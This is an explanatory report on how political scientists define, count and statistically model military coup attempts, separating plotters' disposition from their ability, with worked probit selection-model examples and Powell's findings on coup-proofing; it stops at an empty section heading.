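# Disposition and ability in political science models of coup attempts

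## What is a coup attempt, and what do disposition and ability mean?

A coup d'état is an illegal seizure of executive power by people who already hold a position inside the state, most often army officers. Political scientists have compiled lists of coups since at least the late 1960s, and they fit statistical models to those lists to learn what makes a country more likely to have one. Many of these models start from the idea that a plotter, such as a colonel who might overthrow the president, must want to act and have some chance of succeeding. Researchers call the desire to act disposition or willingness, and the means to succeed ability or capacity. It is harder to separate the two using records of past coups, and whether researchers can do so depends partly on what the records include.

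### What counts as a coup attempt

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting chief executive. This definition is widely used.

The target rule separates coups from mutinies and lesser kinds of pressure. When a group of Nepalese police revolted against their officers over bad food rations, nobody challenged the prime minister, so Powell and Thyne call it a mutiny. Argentina's military forced out President Frondizi's cabinet in 1959, but Frondizi stayed, and this does not count as a coup either. In South Vietnam in December 1964, officers dissolved the provisional legislature and arrested politicians but left the president in place, which also does not count.

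Scholars disagree more about who can carry out a coup attempt. Samuel Finer, an early theorist of military intervention, counted only the armed forces. Powell and Thyne also count civilian members of the government, because a military-only list would tend to include civilian plots only when soldiers had joined them, and those plots are more likely to succeed. This matters for studies of ability because the list would miss failures such as the 1962 attempt by Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, who could not win over the army.

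People outside the state do not qualify as perpetrators, which excludes civil wars and popular revolutions. The FMLN, a Salvadoran rebel movement, urged soldiers to defect when it launched its 1981 offensive, but no part of the government helped it. Student protests led South Korea's President Rhee to resign in 1960, but no one in the government tried to seize power. Foreigners may assist a coup but not lead it. Iran in 1953 counts because Iranians overthrew Mosaddeq with CIA backing, but Uganda in 1979 does not because the Tanzanian army drove out Idi Amin.

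Some assassinations count as coups, but coders can disagree about which ones. Powell and Thyne count the 1958 killing of King Faisal II by Iraqi conspirators inside the state. They exclude the 1994 killing of Rwanda's President Habyarimana as the work of outsiders. The coding appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, which rechecked their data for autocracies, lists Habyarimana's fall among the successful coups.

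A coup attempt doesn't require a minimum number of deaths, and most are bloodless. It does have to be illegal. When a Thai general advised the prime minister to step down in 2008, it didn't count as a coup attempt because the general was entitled to give that advice. The attempt also has to be visible. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours because the press often misses them and because governments invent them to justify arrests. They also leave out self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes extra power.

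Madagascar in October 2025 is a borderline case. In allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem Isn't Restricted to the Sahel Region* (2025), John Chin of Carnegie Mellon University says the coup attempt began when troops actively joined protests that had been mostly peaceful for weeks. Protesters had also brought down Nepal's government a month earlier, but Chin does not consider that a coup because the army stayed in its quarters.

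Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. By this rule, the Soviet coup of 1991 failed, because it removed Gorbachev for only three. Powell and Thyne admit that a week is somewhat arbitrary, and the Center for Systemic Peace, which keeps another list of coups, requires a month. Coders could instead ask whether the plotters installed a government of their own choosing, but they would then need to know what the plotters wanted. The leaders of Mauritania's 2005 coup, for example, barred members of the military from standing in the elections that followed.

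### How many there have been

Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier datasets into a list of 2,141 candidate events. They checked events with missing or unconfirmed dates against newspaper archives and other records, and rejected about 800. For 171 of these, they found no evidence that anything had happened. In another 167, nobody had openly moved against the executive, and 153 were rebel or insurgent fighting. The final list, which includes a few additions, has 457 attempts in 94 states.

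Two other datasets are in common use. *Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright 2021) introduced Colpus, which records who the coup-makers were, what they wanted and their relationship to the ruling regime. The third dataset is the *Coup d'État Project*, which the Cline Center at the University of Illinois maintains.

| Register | Period | Events | Successful | Failed | Plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
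| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 230 | left out |
| Colpus, as reported by allAfrica | 1946–October 2025 | 601 | 299 | 302 | left out |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 1,161 | 472 | 408 | 281 |

Part of the gap comes from the years each list covers, and much of the rest comes from the rules for what counts as a coup attempt. Without its 281 conspiracies, the Cline total falls to 880. That figure still includes events the other lists would exclude, because the Cline register counts self-coups and attempts by rebels and other outsiders. Its entry for the United States on 6 January 2021, the day of the attack on the Capitol, is labelled both "dissident coup" and "auto-coup".

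The register also grows when the Cline Center adds events from other researchers' lists. According to the version history that the Center published in February 2026, the last two large updates added 161 events. Of these, 66 were events that Powell and Thyne had discarded, 47 came from Colpus, and 48 came from the Center's own annual reviews. The increase from 1,000 to 1,161 events in two years is therefore weak evidence about whether coups are becoming more common.

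Other teams use narrower definitions. The appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* requires at least one perpetrator to be a serving member of the military or security forces, and either a movement of troops or weapons or a public announcement that the leader has been removed. Under these rules, some of Powell and Thyne's failed attempts count as plots, or as rebellions by officers who had already defected. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre 2023), a dataset on the people who led coups, covers 474 coups between 1950 and 2020.

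Even so, the success rate is similar across the datasets, at just under 50 percent in both Powell and Thyne's data and Colpus, and about 54 percent in the Cline register when conspiracies are excluded.

Events since October 2025 push the totals up slightly. Senior officers in Guinea-Bissau deposed President Embaló in late November, and on 7 December soldiers in Benin announced on state television that they had taken over but lost control within a day, as allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* reports. On 29 August 2026 soldiers fought forces loyal to Niger's junta across the capital for several hours before the defence ministry claimed to be back in control, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). If Chin's team accepts all three, Colpus would contain at least 604 attempts, including at least 300 successes, though these totals are calculated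 here and not published. On their data page, Powell and Thyne added the Niger attempt provisionally on the day it happened and warned of "substantial revisions" in the coming weeks, so any current count from their list is also provisional.

### Country-years, and why coups are rare

To model coup attempts, researchers need cases where no attempt happened as well as cases where one did. They usually get these by dividing the data into country-years, each of which is one country observed in one year. Bolivia in 1978 is one row of the table and Bolivia in 1979 is the next. Each row lists facts about the country, such as its income or the size of its army, and whether an attempt took place.

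Nearly all country-years have no coup attempt. If roughly 150 states existed in an average year between 1950 and 2010, the period contains about 9,150 country-years. Powell and Thyne count 457 attempts in that period, or about one for every twenty country-years. The share of country-years with an attempt is slightly lower, since some countries had several in a year. Attempts were rarer in the later years, with Powell and Thyne counting 18 from 2003 to 2010. There were about 190 states then, so that is close to one attempt per 85 country-years. A model that predicted "no coup" everywhere in those years would have been right about 99 percent of the time but would have missed every attempt.

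The rarity of coup attempts also makes their success hard to study. Researchers have thousands of observations for studying who attempts a coup, but only the few hundred that include an attempt can be used to study who succeeds. With so few, adding or dropping fifty borderline cases can change the results.

### Disposition, ability and coup-proofing

Disposition is how much an actor wants to seize power, given the gains, the grievances and the consequences of failure. Colonel Octave Cayard of Haiti is a fairly clear example. In April 1970 he took three Coast Guard cutters and shelled the palace of the dictator François Duvalier. A White House assessment quoted in the appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* called him "a politically ambitious officer" and noted that he had joined in planning a takeover the previous summer, when Duvalier had a heart attack. Duvalier had also sidelined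 Cayard's branch of the forces. Disposition covers this ambition and resentment but not the ships, which are a matter of ability.

Ability is the capacity to organise an attempt and carry it through. Cayard had little, because the wider rebellion he hoped for never came, and he sailed to the American base at Guantánamo with his crews. Benin's plotters in December 2025 had more, for a few hours. About a dozen men broadcast from the national television station, occupied a military camp and took the two most senior army officers hostage. Then Nigeria sent fighter jets, and the West African bloc Ecowas sent troops. In Modern Ghana's *Benin's failed coup*, Chin argues that any soldiers still waiting to see who would win then concluded that the loyalists would. On this account, ability depends only partly on weapons. A dozen men cannot hold a country unless the rest of the army joins them or stands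 aside, and its choice depends on who it expects to win.

Coup-proofing means the measures a leader takes to lower the military's disposition or ability to attempt a coup. Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, sorts these measures by whether they act on the military's willingness or its ability. Duvalier reduced the regular army's ability to act on its own by breaking it up and relying on forces outside its chain of command, including a militia, the Tonton Macoute. Setting up rival forces is called counterbalancing. Powell opens with a gentler example of reducing ability. Within six months of the end of the Revolutionary War, the United States had cut the Continental Army to 700 men, and it soon cut the force to 80 privates guarding stores at Fort Pitt and West Point, plus a few officers. Paying soldiers better would instead reduce their willingness, by giving them less reason to want a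 change.

### The decision to attempt

A short piece of algebra ties these terms together. Take the plotter's present situation as zero. Let B be what the plotter would gain over that situation by succeeding, C what the plotter would lose by failing (a career, or a life), and p the chance of success as the plotter judges it beforehand. Success brings B with probability p, and failure costs C with probability 1 − p. A plotter who cares only about the expected result makes the attempt when

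pB − (1 − p)C > 0.

Multiplying out gives pB − C + pC > 0, so p(B + C) > C, and the plotter acts when p is greater than

p* = C / (B + C).

This p* is the threshold, the chance of success at which an attempt breaks even. Suppose the loss from failure is three times the gain from success, with B = 1 and C = 3. Then p* = 3/4 = 0.75. At p = 0.8 the attempt is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, so the plotter goes ahead. At p = 0.7 it is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the plotter does not.

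The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Because the plotter measures both against the status quo, a coup becomes more attractive when the status quo worsens, even if nothing about the coup has changed. An officer who expects to lose his post in a purge next month has more to gain by acting and less to lose by failing, so his threshold drops.

In this scheme, B and C represent disposition and set the threshold, while p represents ability. Because p is also part of the decision, ability affects whether an attempt happens as well as how it ends. The plotter in the example decided to act when p rose from 0.7 to 0.8, though what he wanted had not changed. The study *coups and regimes* builds on this point by hypothesizing that the outcome plotters expect is a critical determinant of whether coups occur. Some events affect both disposition and ability.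 Mass protests, according to Chin's allAfrica article, give plotters cover as well as motive.

The 50 percent success rate is also surprising under this rule. If every plotter had a threshold of 0.75 and judged the odds correctly, more than three in four attempts should succeed. Only about half do, so either plotters overrate their chances, or many of them would gain more from success than they would lose from failure, which puts their thresholds below one half. The success rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

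## Where does the distinction between disposition and opportunity come from?

The idea that soldiers need both a reason and a chance to seize power is older than the statistical study of coups. Later researchers adapted the version in Finer's *The Man on Horseback* (1962), which explains military intervention in general rather than only coups. Finer used "intervention" to mean the armed forces imposing their own policies or people in place of those of the recognised civilian authorities. This includes overthrowing a president, but also getting a minister dismissed by threatening to disobey.

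By Finer's count, soldiers had intervened since the First World War in well over half of the 79 states that existed by 1955. He thought people were wrong to treat these cases as lapses from a natural state of obedience. An army is better organised than any civilian body, has public prestige and holds nearly all the weapons, so Finer wanted to explain why it ever obeys. *On Horseback for How Much Longer?* (1994), a retrospective essay on the book, credits him with reversing a tacit assumption.

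Finer started from the premise that almost any modern army could overpower its government. Since strength then couldn't explain why some armies do so and others don't, he looked for the explanation in what officers want and in their circumstances.

### Finer's two conditions

Finer wrote that the military "must have both occasion and disposition" to intervene. Disposition combines a conscious motive with the will to act on it, and he gave motive and will a chapter each.

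The motive that officers usually profess is the national interest. Some armies take this to mean that they should rule, and others that they should step in, settle a dispute between politicians and leave. Finer accepted that some of these claims were sincere, but he also found narrower interests at work:

- **Class.** Egypt's military academy began admitting lower-class recruits in 1936. Nasser and other officers of that generation resented the country's social elite, and after taking power in 1952 they broke up its parties and its estates.
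- **Region.** In 1938, 161 of Yugoslavia's 165 serving generals were Serbs, and the army was the main support of a centralising policy directed against the Croats.
- **The army as a corporation.** Guatemala's officers refused to arm a workers' militia in 1954, and the next day they demanded President Arbenz's resignation.
- **Personal careers.** Spain had 21,000 officers for about 200,000 men in 1931, including 690 generals. Promotion was slow, pay was poor and government offered better jobs.

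Finer didn't think any one of these was enough. Venezuela's armed forces intervened in favour of the party Acción Democrática in 1945, against it in 1948 and for it again in 1958, and he pointed out that the country's ruling class had not changed each time.

Motives lead to action only when officers are in the mood to act. Finer's account of this mood starts with soldiers' awareness of themselves as a separate group and adds a grievance and a sense of overwhelming power. He thought that in some cases the mood consisted entirely of injured pride. Greek officers who escaped the Turkish capture of Smyrna in 1922 formed a revolutionary committee, forced the king to abdicate and had six ministers and generals executed for the defeat.

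Finer admitted that evidence of mood existed for only a handful of cases, and that armies that have intervened say more about their reasons than armies that have stayed loyal. In *Politics and the Russian Army*, Taylor similarly complains that many studies look only at cases where a coup occurred. A grievance found before every coup may be just as common in countries that never had one.

*Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk* (Belkin and Schofer 2003) summarises Finer's account of opportunity, the other half of the scheme. Finer named three sources: civilians' dependence on the armed forces in wartime, domestic crises such as civil wars or power vacuums, and the military's popularity. Germany in the First World War had both wartime dependence and a popular military. By 1917, Generals Hindenburg and Ludendorff had so much prestige that they could force out the chancellor, Bethmann-Hollweg,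 by threatening to resign.

Since Finer required both conditions, either one alone should not produce a takeover. Pakistan before 1958 looks like opportunity without disposition. General Ayub Khan said on seizing power that year that he had several times refused an offer from Ghulam Mohammad, a former governor-general, to take over the country. (A general who has just staged a coup has good reason to stress how long he held back.)

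Finer expected that when officers wanted to intervene but the public was firmly attached to its civilian institutions, intervention would be weaker, with officers working through those institutions or from behind them. Imperial Germany seems to fit. Between 1871 and 1914, military pressure helped to remove two chancellors and four other ministers, but there was no coup. However, Finer also thought the German officers mainly wanted to protect the army's autonomy, so they may not have attempted a coup because they already had most of what they wanted. The case therefore doesn't show whether they lacked the disposition or the opportunity for a coup.

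The two halves of the scheme also overlap. Finer wrote that public attachment to civilian institutions affects both the form intervention takes and whether soldiers want to intervene at all. His account of mood also mixes the two, because a sense of overwhelming power is partly a judgement about the chance of success. Finer put both this sense of power and the grievance under disposition, but in the algebra of the decision to attempt a coup, the sense of power belongs with p and the grievance with B and C.

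### Causes outside the army

Samuel Huntington, an American political scientist, offered two explanations of military intervention. The first, in *The Soldier and the State* (1957), was that professional officers stay out of politics because their own work absorbs them. Finer wrote his book partly in reply. He argued that the German and Japanese officer corps were highly professional and intervened anyway. He also thought Huntington's definition of professionalism protected the theory from counterexamples, since any army that intervened could be called less than fully professional.

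Finer added that professionalism can itself cause intervention. Officers may see themselves as servants of the state rather than of the government in power, or resent being used as police against their own countrymen. Such resentment was one of the reasons for Turkey's 1960 coup. In Finer's view, an army holds back because it believes civilians have the right to decide.

Huntington's second explanation, in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), placed the causes of coups outside the army. He argued that soldiers intervene because political institutions are weak. Where parties, assemblies and courts can't settle conflicts between social groups, each group uses whatever means it has: students riot, workers strike and the army stages a coup. He called such societies praetorian, after the Praetorian Guard, which installed and overthrew Roman emperors. On this view, officers' grievances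 don't explain much, because officers have grievances everywhere.

Institutional weakness helps explain why interventions recur in the same countries, but it is less useful for explaining what soldiers do when they intervene. Venezuela's institutions were weak from 1945 to 1958, but we need to know the army's motives to explain why it fought for Acción Democrática in one year and against it three years later. Belkin and Schofer, reviewing the statistical literature, also found very little evidence for the praetorian theory.

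Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968) is written as instructions for carrying out a coup, so it takes the plotter's wish to do so for granted. According to Belkin and Schofer, Luttwak set three preconditions: only a small fraction of the population can take part in politics, no foreign power can thwart the plot, and power is concentrated in a political centre. Each makes a coup easier to carry out. People with no part in politics are less likely to resist a change of ruler, and a state with one centre gives the plotters fewer places to capture. The second condition rules out foreign intervention such as Nigeria's use of jets against the plotters in Benin.

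Luttwak's preconditions are therefore mostly about p, even though they describe the country rather than the conspirators. Ekkart Zimmermann's 1983 survey of research on political violence reintroduced motive by separating "push" factors, which motivate officers, from "pull" factors, which make a coup possible. Belkin and Schofer treat Finer, Luttwak and Zimmermann as sharing one distinction under different names, but they criticise it on the grounds that a country may have few coups either because it is stable or because its ruler is good at preventing them.

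"Pull" is a slightly misleading word for possibility because it suggests attraction, which is a matter of disposition, while its definition is about opportunity. A power vacuum makes a coup easier, but it may also tempt an officer who had no plans for one, or alarm an officer who fears that a rival will fill it first.

### How opportunity became ability

In a 1999 review of research on civil-military relations, Peter Feaver divided the methods of civilian control into those that reduce the military's ability to defy civilians and those that reduce its disposition to do so. The first group includes rival forces and restrictions on where troops are stationed. The second includes choosing loyal officers, paying them well and teaching them to respect civilian authority.

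In this division, "ability" replaces Finer's "opportunity", but it means something different. Finer's opportunities are wars, crises and public moods, which happen to both the army and the government. Ability belongs to the soldiers and includes their numbers, weapons, position near the capital and capacity to coordinate. Powell also uses "ability" in this sense.

The change had clear advantages. A ruler can do little about a power vacuum but can create a presidential guard, so researchers can study ability as something governments choose. It is also easier to count armed units than to measure a crisis. And ability can differ between plotters in the same country. The commander of a tank brigade outside the capital and a colonel on a distant border face the same national crisis, but their chances of success are very different.

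Finer's scheme had no obvious place for such differences. One of his footnotes quotes an account of Iraq's 1958 coup that attributes the outcome partly to the "resource and courage of a handful of conspirators" and the irresolution of others. Courage under pressure fits better under ability than under either of Finer's headings, because it is neither a motive nor an outside condition.

But some of the factors Finer had identified became harder to classify. If the public despises the government, officers may share the feeling, which gives them a motive for a coup, and fewer people will defend the government, which improves the coup's odds. Finer's category of opportunity could include the second effect. If ability means only the resources soldiers have, the government's unpopularity has to be classified under willingness, which leaves out its effect on the odds. The same problem arises when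 a government depends on the military in wartime, because this gives generals leverage over civilians without adding soldiers.

Some measures don't fit neatly into the newer scheme either. A purge can reduce ability by breaking up the networks plotters need, but it can also give the officers who survive it a reason to act. Finer traced Syria's 1954 coup partly to resentment and fear after General Shishakli purged the officer corps. Powell discusses purges under the heading "structure meets disposition".

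### The early coup scores

While theorists were dividing up the causes of coups, other researchers had begun to measure military intervention. In 1967, Robert Putnam rated Latin American countries on how far their armies intervened in politics and looked for social and economic conditions that went with high ratings. Needler (1975), in *Military Motivations in the Seizure of Power*, listed comparing countries and examining officers' motives as two standard ways of studying coups. The statistical work mostly compared countries, because yearbooks had data on income and army size but not on officers' motives.

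Researchers also had to decide how to measure a country's coup activity. In *The Coup d'Etat in Theory and Practice*, a 1974 study of 31 African countries in the 1960s, Wells gave a country 10 points for a successful coup, 3 for a failed attempt and 1 for a plot that became public. He added one to the total and divided it by the number of years the country had been independent, up to a maximum of ten, because a colony couldn't have a coup of its own.

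The table shows his four highest-scoring countries, each with ten years counted. The last column, calculated for this report, shows their scores if a success counts for 5 points instead of 10 and the other weights stay the same.

| Country | Successes | Failures | Plots | Wells's score | Score at 5 per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahomey (now Benin) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Nigeria | 4 | 0 | 2 | 42 | 22 |
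| Congo-Brazzaville | 3 | 3 | 2 | 41 | 26 |
| Congo-Kinshasa | 2 | 4 | 5 | 37 | 27 |

Dahomey ranks first under Wells's weights and third under the alternative, while Congo-Kinshasa moves from last to first. Congo-Kinshasa had six attempts and Dahomey five, but fewer of Congo-Kinshasa's succeeded, so their ranks depend on how successful and failed attempts are weighted.

A little algebra shows what the score combines. If a country has n attempts, a share q of them succeed and k further plots come to light, its score before the adjustment for years is

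10nq + 3n(1 − q) + k = n(3 + 7q) + k.

A country with no plots and ten failed attempts scores 30 points, and so does a country with no plots and three successful attempts. The first may have many officers who badly want power but are poor at taking it. In the second, officers may rarely try but face almost no resistance when they do. A regression using the score treats the two countries as identical. If rival armed forces make coups fail without discouraging anyone from trying, the score falls, and a reader could wrongly conclude that soldiers had become less inclined to act.

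Plots add a further complication, because a government that has good informers, or that invents conspiracies, will raise its own score.

Wells tested social and economic conditions, such as literacy and urbanisation, alongside military ones, such as the size of the army. The social and economic variables alone accounted for about 16 percent of the variation in scores, the military ones for about 23 percent, and the two sets together for 56 percent. He concluded that such conditions "should not be discounted out of hand", disagreeing with writers who thought African coups depended entirely on personalities and circumstances.

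The 56 percent is less impressive than it looks because the combined analysis used about 14 variables to explain 31 scores. On average, 14 variables filled with random numbers would account for about 47 percent (14/30) of the variation. Wells also took his military figures from 1968 to 1970, after most of the coups he was explaining. Finer had already observed that military budgets often rise sharply after a coup, so the correlation of 0.37 that Wells found between the defence budget and the score could arise because coups raised budgets.

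Wells built an index of how far a country's economic and political life was concentrated in its capital, and it had almost no simple correlation with the coup score (0.03). This is a poor test of Luttwak's precondition, because concentration of power should matter most for whether a coup succeeds, and Wells's score can't separate success from the number of attempts. Powell's later selection model deals with this by using separate equations for attempts and success.

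## How do statistical models separate attempting a coup from succeeding?

Most statistical studies of coups before Powell's used a single equation. Some researchers counted only successful coups, including John Londregan and Keith Poole, who argued in 1990 that "there is no such thing as 'half a coup'" (quoted in Powell). Others combined successes, failures and plots into a weighted score like Wells's. Powell used two linked equations, one for whether an attempt happens and one for whether it succeeds, and he believed he was the first to do this for coups.

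### Why one equation is not enough

If a country has at most one attempt a year, its chance of a successful coup is a product:

P(successful coup) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

Suppose officers in one country attempt a coup in 10 percent of years and succeed 30 percent of the time, while officers in another attempt one in only 4 percent of years but succeed 75 percent of the time. Both countries have a successful coup in 3 percent of years, so a researcher who counts only successes would treat them as identical. Similarly, if better tanks halve the number of attempts within one country but double the success rate, the number of successful coups doesn't change, and the tanks appear to have no effect.

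Counting successful and failed attempts alike keeps the outcome from affecting the count, but whether anyone attempts a coup still depends on both disposition and ability. A potential plotter may hold back because he is content or because he expects to lose. If attempts fall after a ruler sets up a presidential guard and raises army pay, a count of attempts won't show which change was responsible.

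A researcher could fit one model to all country-years to explain attempts and a second to the attempts alone to explain success. But attempts aren't a random sample of country-years. Imagine 1,000 country-years with badly paid armies and 1,000 with well-paid ones. In each group, half the country-years have skilled plotters and half have clumsy ones. Whatever the army is paid, skilled plotters would succeed in 80 percent of attempts and clumsy plotters in 20 percent.

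Badly paid plotters are angry, so skilled and clumsy ones each try in 50 of 500 cases. The skilled succeed 40 times and the clumsy 10 times, for an overall success rate of 50 percent. Well-paid plotters need better odds before they will risk an attempt, so the skilled try in only 30 of 500 cases and the clumsy in 5. Of these 35 attempts, 25 succeed, or 71 percent. A researcher comparing the two groups of attempts would conclude that higher pay helps coups succeed, even though it only discouraged plotters, especially the clumsy ones.

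### The selection model, step by step

A selection model corrects for this by estimating both stages together. The attempt equation gives each country-year a score, A*, for how strongly its conditions favour an attempt:

A* = xβ + u.

Here x stands for the features researchers have measured, such as spending per soldier, β for the weight on each, and u for everything they haven't measured. Nobody observes A*, so researchers assume that an attempt happens whenever A* is above zero.

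In a probit model, u follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability of an attempt is Φ(xβ), where Φ(k) is the share of the area under the curve that lies to the left of k. A country-year with xβ = −1.645 has a 5 percent chance of an attempt.

The weights are changes in a score, so their effect on the probability depends on the starting point. Powell estimates that military rule adds 0.338 to the attempt score. He puts the chance of an attempt under a civilian regime at .027, which corresponds to a score of about −1.93. Adding 0.338 gives −1.59, or a probability of about .055, which is the figure he reports for military regimes. (The notes under his results call the models logistic regressions, but a logistic model with this weight would give about .037, so the figures fit the probit model he describes in the text.)

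The success equation has the same form:

S* = zγ + v,

where z contains the features that might affect the outcome, γ their weights and v the unmeasured influences. An attempt succeeds when S* is above zero. In country-years without an attempt, the outcome is missing, which is different from a failure.

The attempt and success equations are linked because their error terms, u and v, can be correlated, with correlation ρ. A split in the ruler's bodyguard that outsiders never hear about would make an attempt more likely and also more likely to succeed, which pushes ρ above zero. Fear of arrest could push ρ below zero, because officers who expect to be arrested soon may attempt a coup even when it is unlikely to succeed.

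Each country-year then falls into one of three groups, with these probabilities:

- no attempt: 1 − Φ(xβ)
- an attempt that succeeds: Φ₂(xβ, zγ; ρ)
- an attempt that fails: Φ₂(xβ, −zγ; −ρ)

Φ₂ is the two-variable version of Φ. The researcher looks for the values of β, γ and ρ that make the observed record of successes, failures and years without an attempt most probable.

If ρ is zero, the probability that a coup is attempted and succeeds becomes Φ(xβ) × Φ(zγ), and two separate probits would give the same results. Otherwise the difference can be large. Suppose a country-year has a 5 percent chance of an attempt, and its measured features imply even odds of success (zγ = 0). Attempts in such conditions succeed about 88 percent of the time if ρ = 0.5, but only about 12 percent of the time if ρ = −0.5.

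The method comes from the economist James Heckman, who in 1979 proposed fitting the first equation, calculating a correction term from it and adding that term to the second. His version suits continuous outcomes, such as wages. Because success is a yes-or-no outcome, Powell used Van de Ven and Van Praag's 1981 version, which has a probit at both stages.

The correction works best when at least one variable affects attempts but not success. Without one, the estimate of ρ depends heavily on the assumption of a bell curve. Powell's two equations contain nearly the same variables, and his tables give no estimate of ρ, so it isn't clear how much linking the equations changed his results.

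### What Powell measured

Powell's interest in ability begins with two presidents whom soldiers removed over term limits. Manuel Zelaya of Honduras fell in 2009 after trying to abolish them, and Mamadou Tandja of Niger fell in 2010 after abolishing them. But Ecuador had loosened its limit for Rafael Correa a year before Zelaya fell, and Nicaragua, Chad and Algeria abolished theirs at around the same time, and none of the four had a coup. Powell concludes that plotters in different countries may share a motive but differ in their capacity to act on it. The comparison is only suggestive, since a broken term limit may be just the public justification for a coup, and officers in Ecuador may not have cared about their country's limit.

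His dissertation tests the idea on 151 states from 1962 to 2008, using the Powell-Thyne list of coups. He wanted to measure soldiers' grievances directly, but the press rarely reports pay cuts and forced retirements unless a coup follows. He used military spending per soldier instead, assuming that well-funded soldiers are happier with the status quo.

He also used a mechanisation index, the number of tanks and other armoured vehicles per 100 soldiers, which covers 153 countries from 1979 to 2001. The index is a rough measure of the military equipment, or "toys", that Huntington had advised new democracies to give their armies.

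Powell used three measures of rival forces: the paramilitary share of all armed personnel, the number of organisations able to fight on the ground, and Belkin and Schofer's counterbalancing score, which combines the number of rival organisations with their size. A simple count of organisations ignores their strength. Togo and Kenya each have one paramilitary organisation able to fight on land, but Togo's has 750 members and faces an army more than ten times as large, while Kenya's is a quarter of the size of the regular army and by one description could crush it alone. The counterbalancing score includes size, but it ends in 1986, and about three-quarters of its values are interpolated from neighbouring years.

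He measured purges in two ways, as the percentage change in the number of soldiers over three years and as the loss of political power by ethnic groups. For the second, he added up how many steps each group fell on a scale from monopoly of power down to active discrimination.

### What he found

The table gives Powell's estimates, with standard errors in brackets. A negative number means that a higher value of the measure goes with fewer attempts or a lower chance of success. Each row comes from a separate pair of equations.

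| Measure | Attempts | Success | Country-years | Of which in success equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per soldier | −0.095 (0.038) | −0.262 (0.108) | 5,002 | 231 |
| Mechanisation | −0.092 (0.053) | 0.062 (0.092) | 1,203 | 49 |
| Paramilitary share | −0.025 (0.022) | −0.096 (0.054) | 4,995 | 231 |
| Ground-combat organisations | 0.009 (0.080) | −0.311 (0.167) | 3,019 | 141 |
| Counterbalancing score | −0.042 (0.045) | −0.175 (0.107) | 1,444 | 83 |
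| Ethnic purge | 0.047 (0.032) | −0.033 (0.101) | 4,947 | 225 |
| Change in troop numbers | −0.086 (0.081) | −0.033 (0.201) | 4,865 | 222 |

Spending per soldier has the most reliable effect on attempts. Raising it from the lowest to the highest value in the data cuts the yearly probability of an attempt from .064 to .008. Raising it from the 20th to the 80th percentile, which is closer to a choice a government might face, cuts the probability from .033 to .019.

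Higher military spending also goes with a lower chance of success, which complicates a simple division between disposition and ability. Better-funded soldiers should be more capable, so their coups should succeed more often. Powell suggests that most of a well-funded army has reason to resist a faction that tries to seize power. On that reading, spending affects the disposition of bystanders as well as plotters, and the bystanders' disposition helps determine the plotters' probability of success, p.

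Mechanisation is associated with fewer coup attempts but has no clear effect on their success. Attempts are 31 percent less likely at the 80th percentile of mechanisation than at the 20th, though this estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, the loosest conventional threshold. The success equation uses 49 cases, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

Rival forces have the opposite pattern. None of the three measures has a significant effect on attempts, but all three are associated with a lower chance of success. As the counterbalancing score rises from the 20th to the 80th percentile, the success rate falls from .69 to .36. Over the same range for ground-combat organisations, it falls from .77 to .22.

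These effects are large, but Powell marks all three as significant only at the 10 percent level. The counterbalancing estimate, based on 83 cases, is right at that threshold, about 1.64 standard errors from zero. The agreement between the measures is also weaker support than it appears, because they overlap heavily and draw on many of the same coups.

The missing effect on attempts needs the same caution. A fall from .69 to .36 is a drop of about 0.85 on the probit scale, which implies that the shift in the counterbalancing score was about 4.9 units. With the same shift in the attempt equation, a country with a 3 percent chance of an attempt would drop to about 1.9 percent. That is nearly as large a proportional cut as the one from spending. But the uncertainty around it runs from roughly 0.6 percent to 4.9 percent, so the data are compatible with strong deterrence and also with rival forces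 provoking more attempts. (This is a rough calculation that ignores any correlation between the two equations.)

If counterbalancing halves a coup's odds of success, it should deter at least some of the rational plotters in Powell's theory. The apparent absence of deterrence may arise because leaders build rival forces when they already expect a coup, which would hide some of the deterrent effect.

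Purges are a poor predictor of both coup attempts and coup success. Their effects may cancel out, since a purge removes disloyal officers but angers others. Powell gives the example of Kenya, where President Daniel arap Moi filled the army with members of his own Kalenjin group. The air force, which was still largely Luo and Kikuyu, attempted a coup in 1982.

The measures are also poor. The United States and much of Europe cut their armies after the Cold War, and South Africa did so after apartheid, but these cuts look like purges in a measure of troop numbers. The ethnic measure is zero in 90 percent of cases. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether purging officers works.

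### Zaire

Powell illustrates his theory with Mobutu Sese Seko, who seized power in Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) in 1965 and held it for more than 30 years. Mobutu first tried to build a professional army. Then in 1966 the high command objected to his choice of prime minister, Colonel Leonard Mulamba. Mobutu gave in and dismissed Mulamba, and he came to fear the army he was improving.

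Between 1966 and 1975, spending per soldier rose from $1,280 to $2,687 while the army grew from 25,000 to 55,000. After that, Mobutu relied increasingly on rival forces. Zaire's scores for counterbalancing and ground-combat organisations, both low before 1975, were in the 90th percentile by 1980. Plotters faced a presidential division, a civil guard, a military intelligence service and several separate brigades.

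Powell writes that these obstacles deterred plotters from trying. Steven Metz, an analyst at the US Army War College, wrote in 1996 that the rival forces "did not prevent coup attempts" but had "kept them from succeeding". Powell replies that Metz was counting plots that nobody tried to carry out. The case therefore supports the view that rival forces deter attempts if an attempt has to be overt, but the view that they make attempts fail if plots count too. Since Mobutu had also raised spending, we can't tell from this case which policy kept him in office.

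### Wealth and spending

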